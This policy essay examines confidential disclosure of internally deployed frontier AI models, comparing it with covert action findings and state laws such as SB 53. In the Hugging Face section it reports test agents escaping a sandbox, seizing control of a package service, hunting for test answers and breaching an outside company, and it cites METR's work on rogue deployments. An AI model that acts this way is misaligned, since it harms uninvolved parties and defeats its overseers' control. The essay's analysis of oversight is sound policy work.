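# Confidential Notices of Internal AI Deployment, Modeled on Covert Action Findings

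## What is undisclosed internal deployment, and why might outsiders need to know of it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually use a new model internally before they sell it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, and people outside may not know it exists for weeks or months. US law has a procedure for another kind of secret activity, covert action, in which the government tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. The president must approve the operation in a signed, written "finding" and report it to a few members of Congress. A comparable rule for AI would require a company to file a signed, confidential notice when it deploys a powerful model internally. The value of such a rule depends first on what companies do with their models before release.

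A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws often set the threshold at training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The system must already work and do useful tasks, which distinguishes deployment from development. An undisclosed model is an internally deployed model whose existence or capabilities the company has not revealed to outsiders.

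### One model from training to release

Developers save "snapshots" of a model during training and keep variant versions, including a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. The internal deployment of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, is unusually well documented. According to its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, early signs in training pointed to a large jump in ability. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before giving staff wide access, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems.

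The model passed, and staff began to use an early version on February 24, 2026. Tests then showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" flaws (security holes unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided to offer it only to a few partners, for defensive work. When the company announced the model, staff had been using some version of it for at least six weeks.

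A day is a short time to judge such a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic itself admitted the most concerning behavior emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic did give the model early to some external testers, including government organizations, and used their results in its risk assessment. The public first heard of it in late March, before the planned announcement, when Fortune reported on draft Anthropic material that had leaked by accident.

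### How internal use differs from public use

When an AI company releases a model to customers, it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, and meters and logs use. Many of these safeguards are removed or relaxed when the company's own staff use a model. Kwon and Casper explain that developers accept weaker safeguards internally because they control the environment and know the users, and because an unrestricted model is more useful for research.

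Safeguards can greatly change what a model will do. When Anthropic later released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, it added filters that detect cybersecurity requests and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without those safeguards scores far higher.

Internal systems also have wider permissions. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, but an internal research system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee with the right access can also rewrite its standing instructions. Companies rely heavily on such systems. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, cites Anthropic's report that its staff's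 output of production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of that code.

Outsiders can learn about a public model because users complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. As Kwon and Casper point out, an internal model produces no such signals, so a regulator cannot independently learn which systems exist or what they do. The regulator could demand the information, but would first need to know enough to ask for it.

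### How far ahead the internal models are

The America First Policy Institute estimated that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in capability. Part of the delay before release is routine, because staff need weeks to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. The institute's example of a delay is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later, so the public knew about it while it was unreleased. Mythos Preview is a better measure of how long a model stays secret, though it is only a single case. About a month passed between the start of its wide internal use and the leak that revealed it.

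A two-month gap, though short, matters more when one generation brings a leap like the one Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview. Two months is also an average, which obscures the models that the public will never get. The institute expects the gap to widen because companies now release some models to selected partners first, so the general public waits longer.

The latest account is starker and less exact. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on more than two dozen sources. They described unreleased models at both companies as "far more powerful" than the public ones and as hard to contain in internal tests. In one public sign of that power, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Employees are also debating whether to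 keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. If a company did that, the lag would never end, and any duty tied to a model's release would never apply.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, in a sandbox that was supposed to have no direct route to the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents escaped on July 8 through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They went looking for the answers to their test, and between July 11 and July 13 they used credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to compromise parts of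 its production infrastructure.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out, and that the company had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered two possibilities, both of which were wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions.

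OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found the link: Hugging Face credentials were among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day. The attribution came nine days after the first compromise.

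OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents that were using the package service as an improvised message board, and on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service and took it offline. Cyber testing resumed on July 7, the day before the escape. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

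The incident is weaker evidence about everyday internal deployment than it first appears, because it happened in a test with safeguards deliberately reduced. Customers could already buy one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it too ran with reduced safeguards in the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that few of its staff used. But the incident also shows that experience with the public product would have been a poor guide to what the models did in the laboratory. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

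A regulator could have learned from a confidential notice that OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with strong hacking skills, but not that a break-in had occurred, because OpenAI itself had not recognized it. After July 16, a regulator holding a few such notices might have asked the companies concerned to check their logs. That might have saved a few days, but only if someone at the regulator had made the connection.

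The episode reached Congress within weeks. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on August 5, and his office published the letter the next day in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Banks cited the break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had inadvertently accessed systems at three outside organizations. One of the three models involved was an internal research model. He argued that testing before release is enough for most products, but an AI model can do harm during testing. He asked what information about undisclosed models matters most for national security and public safety, how hard it would be for China to steal them, and when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially. He also suggested raising the subject with Chinese officials and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. He did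 not specify what a disclosure rule should look like.

### Accidents, theft and insiders

The best-documented reason for outsiders to want to know about internal deployment is that accidents can harm them. OpenAI's test damaged Hugging Face, which had no part in it. This was not an isolated incident. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating that many cases. The total presumably includes both trivial and grave events, so it is weak evidence of how severe they were.

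METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, made a more careful assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust against serious countermeasures. It also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its judgment about models from March 2026 is already old.

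Theft is a particular worry for national security officials. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed out that internal models are the first to acquire skills with military uses, such as hacking and designing biological weapons. A foreign government that stole one would have a better tool than the defenders, who would not know what to prepare for. Officials also cannot protect a model they have never heard of. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute observed that the leaked text of the order named only those two models, while according to some reports a successor finished training that month. The institute proposes closing this loophole by requiring or encouraging disclosure to the government.

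The remaining worry is that insiders, meaning executives or employees with privileged access, could misuse a secret model. The institute gives the example of an employee who uses one to carry out cyberattacks on behalf of China. It cites the large share of foreign nationals among AI researchers, but nationality is a crude guide to who would betray an employer. An executive might be the greater danger. An executive who controls a secret model that refuses no requests could use it to gain commercial or political power, and no customer or journalist would be able to notice. So far this is hypothetical, and no incident like the July break-in supports it.

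### The case against

Most internal deployment is routine. Engineers fix bugs, test features and prepare the model for sale, and much of the delay before release is spent making the model safer. A rule that made this period burdensome could push companies to shorten it. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos Preview, despite its gains, could not yet dramatically speed up AI research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. This evidence suggests that if regulators received notices about every internal model, they would mostly be reading about ordinary software development.

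Kwon and Casper note that internal systems change continuously, through retraining and new connections to other tools, without the numbered versions that customers demand. If every change required a new notice, there would be so many that readers could easily miss the important ones. If only a few changes did, a notice could be out of date soon after the company filed it.

Disclosure also puts valuable information at risk. An accurate account of a company's best model and its weaknesses would interest competitors and foreign spies, and every additional reader could leak it. The terms on which companies gave METR access suggest that they care about this, since they could redact non-public information about themselves and any of them could withdraw without the public finding out. METR also credited company staff with substantial effort, and a small developer might struggle to spare the time.

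These drawbacks are real, but the METR exercise suggests that companies can manage them. All four companies let outsiders examine their best internal models, and METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. The risk of leaks is also a much stronger objection to publication than to a short document that only a handful of officials may read. The argument that ordinary work needs no outside attention weakens as AI does more of that work. When a model writes most of a company's code, a faulty or misused model could affect its successors through routine engineering.

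## How does a covert action finding work, and what would change if a company filed one?

Before the US government begins a covert action, the president must normally sign a finding, a short secret document that only a few people may read. US officials have decades of practice with these documents. The requirement comes from section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, which covers hidden efforts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. It excludes some work that can look much the same from outside, including intelligence gathering, ordinary diplomacy, traditional military activity and law enforcement.

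The label decides who in Congress hears about an operation, and when. The intelligence committees normally learn of a covert action in advance. Sensitive military operations go to the defense committees, and the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) notes that advance notice of those is not typical. A president may still prefer to use the CIA. President Trump said openly in October 2025 that he had approved covert action in Venezuela, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). When the CIA appeared to have carried out the campaign's first strike on land, Michigan Public (2025) suggested that Trump might be counting on less scrutiny from lawmakers than a military strike would get.

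A rule for AI companies would also encourage them to sort their activities into those that require notice and those that don't. If the rule exempted testing, OpenAI would not have had to file a notice about the July runs that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, because those runs were a test.

### What the president must put in writing

Under Section 3093, the president may not authorize a covert action without determining that it is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The finding is the written record of this determination.

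A finding must be in writing unless the United States has to act immediately and there is no time to draft one. In that case, officials must make a written record of the president's decision as it happens and turn it into a finding within 48 hours. That deadline applies only to putting the finding in writing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, incorrectly describes it as the deadline for telling Congress.

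Apart from that emergency exception, a president cannot use a finding to approve a covert action, or any part of one, that has already taken place. If a president discovers an unauthorized operation, signing a finding afterwards does not make it lawful.

The finding must also name every department or agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must state whether the president expects to use third parties not subject to US government rules. It cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

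Within those limits the president has great freedom, though a finding cannot override a statute. The BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* quotes Mick Mulroy, a former CIA paramilitary officer and Pentagon official, who overstates this freedom when he says that the finding lays out what the agency may do but that there are no real limitations. A single finding can still authorize a great deal. The BBC cites one from December 1979, in which President Carter let the CIA arm Afghan guerrillas against Soviet forces.

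### Whom the president must tell, and when

The president must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts. The chair of each committee receives a signed copy.

In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests, the president may limit the report to the Gang of Eight. These are the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president may add other congressional leaders, and must explain in writing why the full committees cannot see the finding. The president must also tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it.

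Congress added a review of this restriction in 2010. Within 180 days, the president must either give every member of both committees access to the finding or give the eight leaders a new written statement of why access must stay limited. Each new statement starts another 180 days, so the restriction can last indefinitely.

A president can also begin an operation without telling anyone in Congress, but must later inform the committees fully, "in a timely fashion", and explain why there was no prior notice. The law does not define "timely" in days. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 report for members of Congress, notes that a president who tells nobody in advance apparently has to inform the full committees afterwards, while one who tells the eight leaders in advance can limit notice to them.

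Patell and Guest argue that these provisions could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. They would replace "timely" with a fixed period, abolish the renewable 180-day restriction, and send notices to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force. They are right about "timely", but they overstate the problem with the Gang of Eight, because the rest of each committee knows that a finding exists and can press for more information.

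The duty to inform continues after the first report. The director of national intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. They must also hand over material that the committees request, such as the legal basis for an operation, with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

A significant change to an approved operation requires a fresh written notice, under the same rules as the original finding. So does a "significant undertaking" within an existing finding. To decide whether something is significant, the president must consider six things:

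- a significant risk to life
- a need for wider legal authority
- heavy spending or use of other resources
- whether a separate rule on intelligence funding requires notification
- a risk of exposing intelligence sources or methods
- foreseeable, serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked

For restricted findings, the president must record which members of Congress received the document and on what date. The president must also have a written plan for each type of activity in a covert action, setting out how to respond if it becomes public without permission.

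Congress developed these rules in stages. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required the executive branch to report CIA covert operations to as many as eight committees. A 1980 law created the Gang of Eight option after President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees first. The current section dates from 1991, when Congress rewrote the rules after the Iran-Contra affair.

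### Informed, without a veto

According to the Congressional Research Service, no statute gives Congress a veto over covert actions, and this was deliberate. Senator Howard Baker successfully pushed for a provision in the 1980 law confirming that Congress had no power of approval over any particular operation.

Members cannot stop an operation by withholding consent, but they can object. An administration that knows the leaders of both parties oppose a plan has reason to reconsider it. Representative Peter Hoekstra, who served on the House intelligence committee, recalled complaining to President George W. Bush and getting a policy changed. Congress also controls the money, and another section of the law bars spending on any covert action that lacks a finding.

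A company's notice would work the same way. The regulator could read it, ask questions and complain while the company kept using the AI model. This would burden the company much less than the review of new models that US officials reportedly planned in 2026. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) described a 30-day window during which submitted models would stay in high-security environments and a company's own employees would have limited access to them.

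### Ashley Deeks's "AI Determination"

The most direct attempt to apply these rules to AI is Ashley Deeks's *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, proposed a law for AI that the US government itself uses for national security. The law would not require private developers to file anything.

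The proposal would require the president to sign an "AI Determination" before authorizing a high-risk AI tool. A tool would count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk to life, or if its discovery could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. Both tests closely follow section 3093's list for identifying a significant undertaking. Deeks's examples include AI that could start an armed conflict on its own and AI that leads directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people.

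The determination would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would have to determine that using it was necessary to promote national security, assess that doing so would not break the law, and conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks, a comparison that Section 3093 does not explicitly require.

Deeks proposed a looser notification deadline than the covert action rules set. The president would notify certain committees "within a short period of time" after signing, possibly after the tool was already in use. The committees would then be entitled to current information, including about significant failures and changes. Deeks also suggested banning uses likely to influence US politics or public opinion, which would restrict the government's use of deepfakes.

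If a presidential signature proved too slow or burdensome, Cabinet-level officials could sign for their own agencies. This would weaken the president's direct accountability, which Deeks values in a finding, but a department head may know more about the tool. A company would similarly have to choose whether the chief executive or the head of research should sign.

Some of the benefit would come before Congress saw anything. Several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft findings together, and Deeks expected an AI law to produce a similar process. The requirement to attest that a covert action is necessary also helps ensure that officials have considered the alternatives.

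Deeks developed the idea in a book, *The Double Black Box* (2025). The title refers to AI whose reasoning nobody can fully follow, used inside agencies whose work is already secret. In a Just Security essay previewing the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argued that if Congress could not agree on a full framework, it should at least require reports on the government's use of national security AI. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reported that Deeks returned to the larger plan in a lecture that spring, raising the idea of a presidential sign-off modeled on the covert action statute.

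In a podcast interview, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised a good objection to the book: a signature and a report might make the secret agency more transparent but would reveal nothing about the inner workings of the AI. Deeks mostly agreed, but replied that officials who expect Congress to ask why a system chose one target over another have a reason to insist on systems that can give some explanation. The benefit is modest because, as Deeks also said, an AI system's explanation of itself may be made up.

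Rozenshtein also questioned the book's assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI about as good as a capable human at nearly every mental task) was not imminent. The proposal does not depend on that assumption. Deeks answered that such systems would make the oversight problem worse, and Rozenshtein thought they would make the book's analysis more relevant.

Faiza Patel, co-director of the Brennan Center's liberty and national security program, raised more practical difficulties in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). Patel welcomed reporting to Congress as an improvement on the status quo, but doubted that members and their staff had the expertise to judge what they received, and asked whether they would need case studies or simulations to understand it. Patel also observed that notification laws assume separate, identifiable actions, whereas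 a military AI system may run continuously in the background. This second problem is at least as serious for a company whose staff use a model for most of their work.

### A ban that only Congress can lift

Other writers want to give Congress a veto, which it lacks over covert action. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposed that Congress list certain "Protected Use Cases" and ban the executive branch from using AI in them. These could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. To use a particular AI system in one of them, the president would have to submit a detailed plan for that system and persuade Congress to pass a law allowing it.

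The argument starts with the soldiers and civil servants whom AI would replace. They sometimes refuse unlawful orders because they have consciences and can go to prison. An obedient AI system would not refuse, and it could do the work of a whole department. O'Keefe imagines a system that searches government and commercial data for crimes and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to target political opponents and spare its friends. Congress cannot foresee and regulate every design choice in such a system, but it can examine a finished proposal, roughly as the Senate examines a nominee for high office.

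The plan would describe the model and its safeguards, report test results, and state who may use the system and for what. Congress could attach conditions, including an expiry date. Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and vendors who willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe concedes that this would be difficult for a gridlocked Congress and proposes a new expert office to help it. The approach would still be a poor fit for internal deployment at a company. Undisclosed models are only about two months ahead of public ones, so a model could easily be out of date before Congress finished voting on it.

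O'Keefe would approve testing and development in advance, because agencies cannot propose a well-specified system without first building one. That exemption is sensible for the government, but if applied to AI companies, it would cover much of the activity that outsiders currently cannot see.

Two of O'Keefe's ideas would still be useful in a notice. The first is that judging a particular system is easier than writing rules for all future ones, which is a reason to have companies describe actual models. The second is that an approval could list the modifications that need no further permission, such as security fixes and user interface changes.

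### A company's notice, element by element

The table below adapts the main parts of a finding to a notice that a private developer could file. The third column is one plausible version of that notice, not existing law.

| Element | Covert action finding | Notice from an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | The president | The chief executive | The signer answers to a board and investors, not to voters |
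| Standard | The action is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security | The facts are accurate and complete, and the company has assessed the risks and put the stated safeguards in place | The company vouches for facts and precautions, not for the national interest |
| Recipient | The intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | A regulator or cleared body, which could inform Congress | The recipient is outside the company and does not fund it |
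| Timing | In writing before the action starts, unless the president withholds prior notice | Before staff begin to use the model widely | The start of internal use is harder to date |
| Updates | Significant changes and failures, and a review of restricted access every 180 days | New dangerous abilities, wider permissions, weaker safeguards and serious incidents, plus a regular review | Models change much more often |
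| Sanction | No fine or prison term in section 3093, but no lawful spending without a finding | Fines or other penalties that a legislature would have to create | Penalties have to do the work of the budget |

Companies could send notices about internal models to a federal agency, which would then notify Congress, so that people with technical training read them first. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill that takes this approach, the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which the Commerce Department would receive reports of serious AI incidents and then notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees.

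The emergency exception could be much narrower for a company. A president may have to approve an operation within minutes to save lives, but a developer rarely has to give its whole staff a new model that quickly, except perhaps to contain an attack already under way. Even then, the developer could write down the decision immediately and file the notice within 48 hours.

Under a rule of prior notice, Anthropic would have had to file a notice for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, before February 24, 2026, when its staff began using an early version. At that point the company could have reported signs of a large jump in ability and that the model had passed a 24-hour review. The tests showing that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems came later, so the most important information would have arrived in an update.

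Officials who read the update promptly might have known about the model a few weeks before the public, which learned of it in late March. The practical benefit would have been smaller, because Anthropic gave some government organizations early access for testing anyway. A notice requirement would have turned that voluntary arrangement into a duty that also bound less cooperative companies.

### Where the comparison holds

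Covert action and internal deployment both involve secrets kept for legitimate reasons. Exposing an operation can endanger the people carrying it out. A developer has trade secrets to protect, and if it published a list of the software flaws its model had found, attackers could exploit them before anyone fixed them. The finding procedure allows an operation to stay secret from the public but requires that a few outsiders be told about it.

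Like covert action findings, which only the president signs, these notices would come from few sources, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. METR needed the cooperation of only four for its review of internal models in early 2026. A small group of readers could get to know those companies well, which would be impossible if thousands of firms had to file.

Findings are also worth some trouble because covert actions can kill people and damage relations between countries. There is much less evidence so far of harm from internal models, and the Hugging Face break-in was far less serious than a failed paramilitary operation. The case for notices therefore relies partly on what more capable models could do.

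A company's notice would also share a weakness with a covert action finding, which is that the party under scrutiny writes the document. A reader with no other source of information will find it hard to notice what is missing. Members of Congress depend on the executive branch for information about secret operations, as Deeks stressed in the lecture that Handrinos reported, and a regulator would depend on the developer in the same way.

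### Where it breaks

The president and Congress need things from each other. In the interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Deeks listed some of the ways Congress can press the executive: withholding money, passing laws, holding hearings and delaying nominations. Congress could pass laws about an AI company and call its chief executive to testify, but the company does not need Congress to confirm its managers or pay its staff. A regulator could act on an alarming notice only with powers that another law gave it.

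Congress could bind a company more easily than a president in one respect. Section 3093 lets a president withhold prior notice partly because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the provision recognizes the president's constitutional authority to do so. A company's chief executive has no comparable authority over national security. Companies could raise other legal objections, but Congress would not need to copy the vague promise of "timely" notice into a law for them.

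A company would also have more to fear from the government officials who read its notice. The government buys AI and can restrict its sale, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it temporarily limited foreign access to two Anthropic models. A developer might reasonably worry that a frank notice would lead to a similar order, and so write as little as possible. One remedy is to offer companies something in return. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, suggests that companies could be transparent about their internal systems in exchange for access to energy and government help with security. This might persuade companies already inclined to cooperate, but it would be less useful with one that had something to hide.

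The standard is even harder to transfer. A president can certify that an operation serves a foreign policy objective because setting foreign policy is part of the job. A company uses a new model to write software faster and to build the next model, and usually has no foreign policy objective to certify. If its chief executive had to declare that the deployment was important to national security, the declaration would be either boilerplate or a private firm's opinion on a public question.

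Deeks's weighing of benefits against risks looks like a better candidate, but it is flawed when a company does the weighing, because the company collects most of the benefits of internal use while some of the risks fall on others. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test. A chief executive could sincerely conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks and still leave outsiders worse off. It makes more sense to have the executive sign a statement of things the company can know: what the model did in tests, who may use it, which safeguards are switched off and why the work requires that. A false statement about these would also be easier to prove than a bad judgment.

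Even an honestly signed notice cannot guarantee how the model will behave afterwards, as Anthropic learned with Mythos Preview, because it records only what the company knew on a certain day.

Finally, internal use is continuous, whereas a covert action usually begins with a decision that someone can date. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, describe weeks or months of internal testing and iteration. A model can keep changing throughout that period, with no single moment when its deployment starts. This strengthens Patel's objection, since the model may have changed several times before anyone has read the notice about it.

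The covert action rules offer a partial answer, because some covert actions, such as US support for the Afghan guerrillas, also last for years. Section 3093 requires a new notice only when something significant changes, but agencies must keep the committees informed in between. A company could likewise file one notice for a family of related models and update it when a model gained a dangerous ability or much wider access. The notice could also state in advance which routine changes would need no update, an idea borrowed from O'Keefe.

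This would cut the paperwork, but the company would decide what is significant. A president has the same discretion, but covert operations usually involve several agencies, any of which may object. Inside a company, the decision could fall to the team that built the model and is in a hurry to use it.

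## What must developers already tell governments about models they use internally?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires an AI company to tell a government that its staff have started using a particular new model. California requires large developers to send a state agency periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of AI, and New York will require much the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union requires a notification for each very large model, though lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the requirement covers a model the company never sells. Congress is considering stronger rules, including a draft bill under which government testers would examine a model before the company's staff start using it.

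### California's quarterly summary

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A company can therefore come under the law before it has released anything. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

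SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no transparency report. But a large developer's published safety framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also regularly tell the state what those assessments found.

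Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing, a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", according to the office's filing page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Companies file through a confidential online portal, which also takes reports of serious incidents from developers and the public.

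This is the closest thing to a confidential notice that any American state has in force, but it differs from a covert action finding in almost every way that matters here. A company must summarize its risk assessments but need not list the models its staff use. The clause doesn't require an executive to sign the summary. Summaries are also due on a regular schedule, regardless of what the company is doing. If Anthropic had filed a summary the day before its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, its next one would have been due in late May, more than a month after it announced the model publicly.

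The word "any" also gives companies some discretion. A company has to summarize the assessments it has made, so the value of the filing depends on how often it makes them and how much they cover. The law's best-known ambiguity matters here, because the safety framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and the law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper list several possible meanings, including how long staff have used the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how far the company relies on its output.

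Kwon and Casper treat this word as the threshold for regulated internal use in general, which slightly overstates its reach, because the clause on quarterly summaries refers simply to "internal use". A company could not refuse to file because its use was limited. But it could decide that a model used by one research team did not yet need a full review, and then it would have little to summarize. The little-used research prototype in OpenAI's July test might have been such a model.

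California's interpretation of such words will matter outside the state. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, that California's choices affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York's legislature has already copied the word "extensively" without defining it.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must state in the report whether the incident involved internal use. Because the duty applies even if a model has not been released, a report could in principle alert the state to an undisclosed model.

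The definition is narrower than the name suggests. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, it covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for risks such as a cyberattack or weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, except in a test designed to bring out such deception.

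The break-in at Hugging Face probably did not meet this definition. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, but it is arguable whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. So the incident law in California, where OpenAI is based, may not have covered the clearest recent case of an internal test harming an outside company.

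SB 53 also lets the state learn about internal models from employees. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risk raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give them monthly updates on its response. The same staff may go to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. Kodama and Chen add that a general California statute protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of law. The state learns of a problem this way only if an employee knows about it and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

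### New York's register of developers

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, using the same computing and revenue thresholds and requiring the same quarterly summary of risks from internal use. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the filings.

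A small difference in wording gives New York more control than California over reporting schedules. A California company may choose a different schedule and inform the state, while in New York the company must request one and the office must agree. A developer that wanted to report once a year in New York would probably need a good reason.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is also much shorter than California's, at 72 hours instead of 15 days. The period begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. The difference could have mattered in July 2026. If the agents' takeover of OpenAI's package service, which the company discovered on July 5, had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been July 20, the day OpenAI's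 staff made the link to Hugging Face. New York's would have been July 8, the day the agents escaped. But like California's, New York's definition of an incident covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the shorter deadline might never have applied.

New York's main addition is a register of large developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, its main address and its New York offices, its major owners, and three people the office can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

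New York will learn from the register which companies to ask and whom to call there, but not what they are running, because the statute's list of contents does not include the names or abilities of models. The office may be able to fix this without a new law by requiring companies to list their internally deployed models. Under the act, the statement must contain all the information the office requires, and the office may separately consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Such a rule seems to fit that language, though a company could object that the legislature chose the contents of the statement and left models out.

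The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This may not be much of a limit for a company with staff in the state, since an employee who uses an internal model in Manhattan is presumably operating it there. A developer with no New York presence could stay off the register as long as it used its model only internally.

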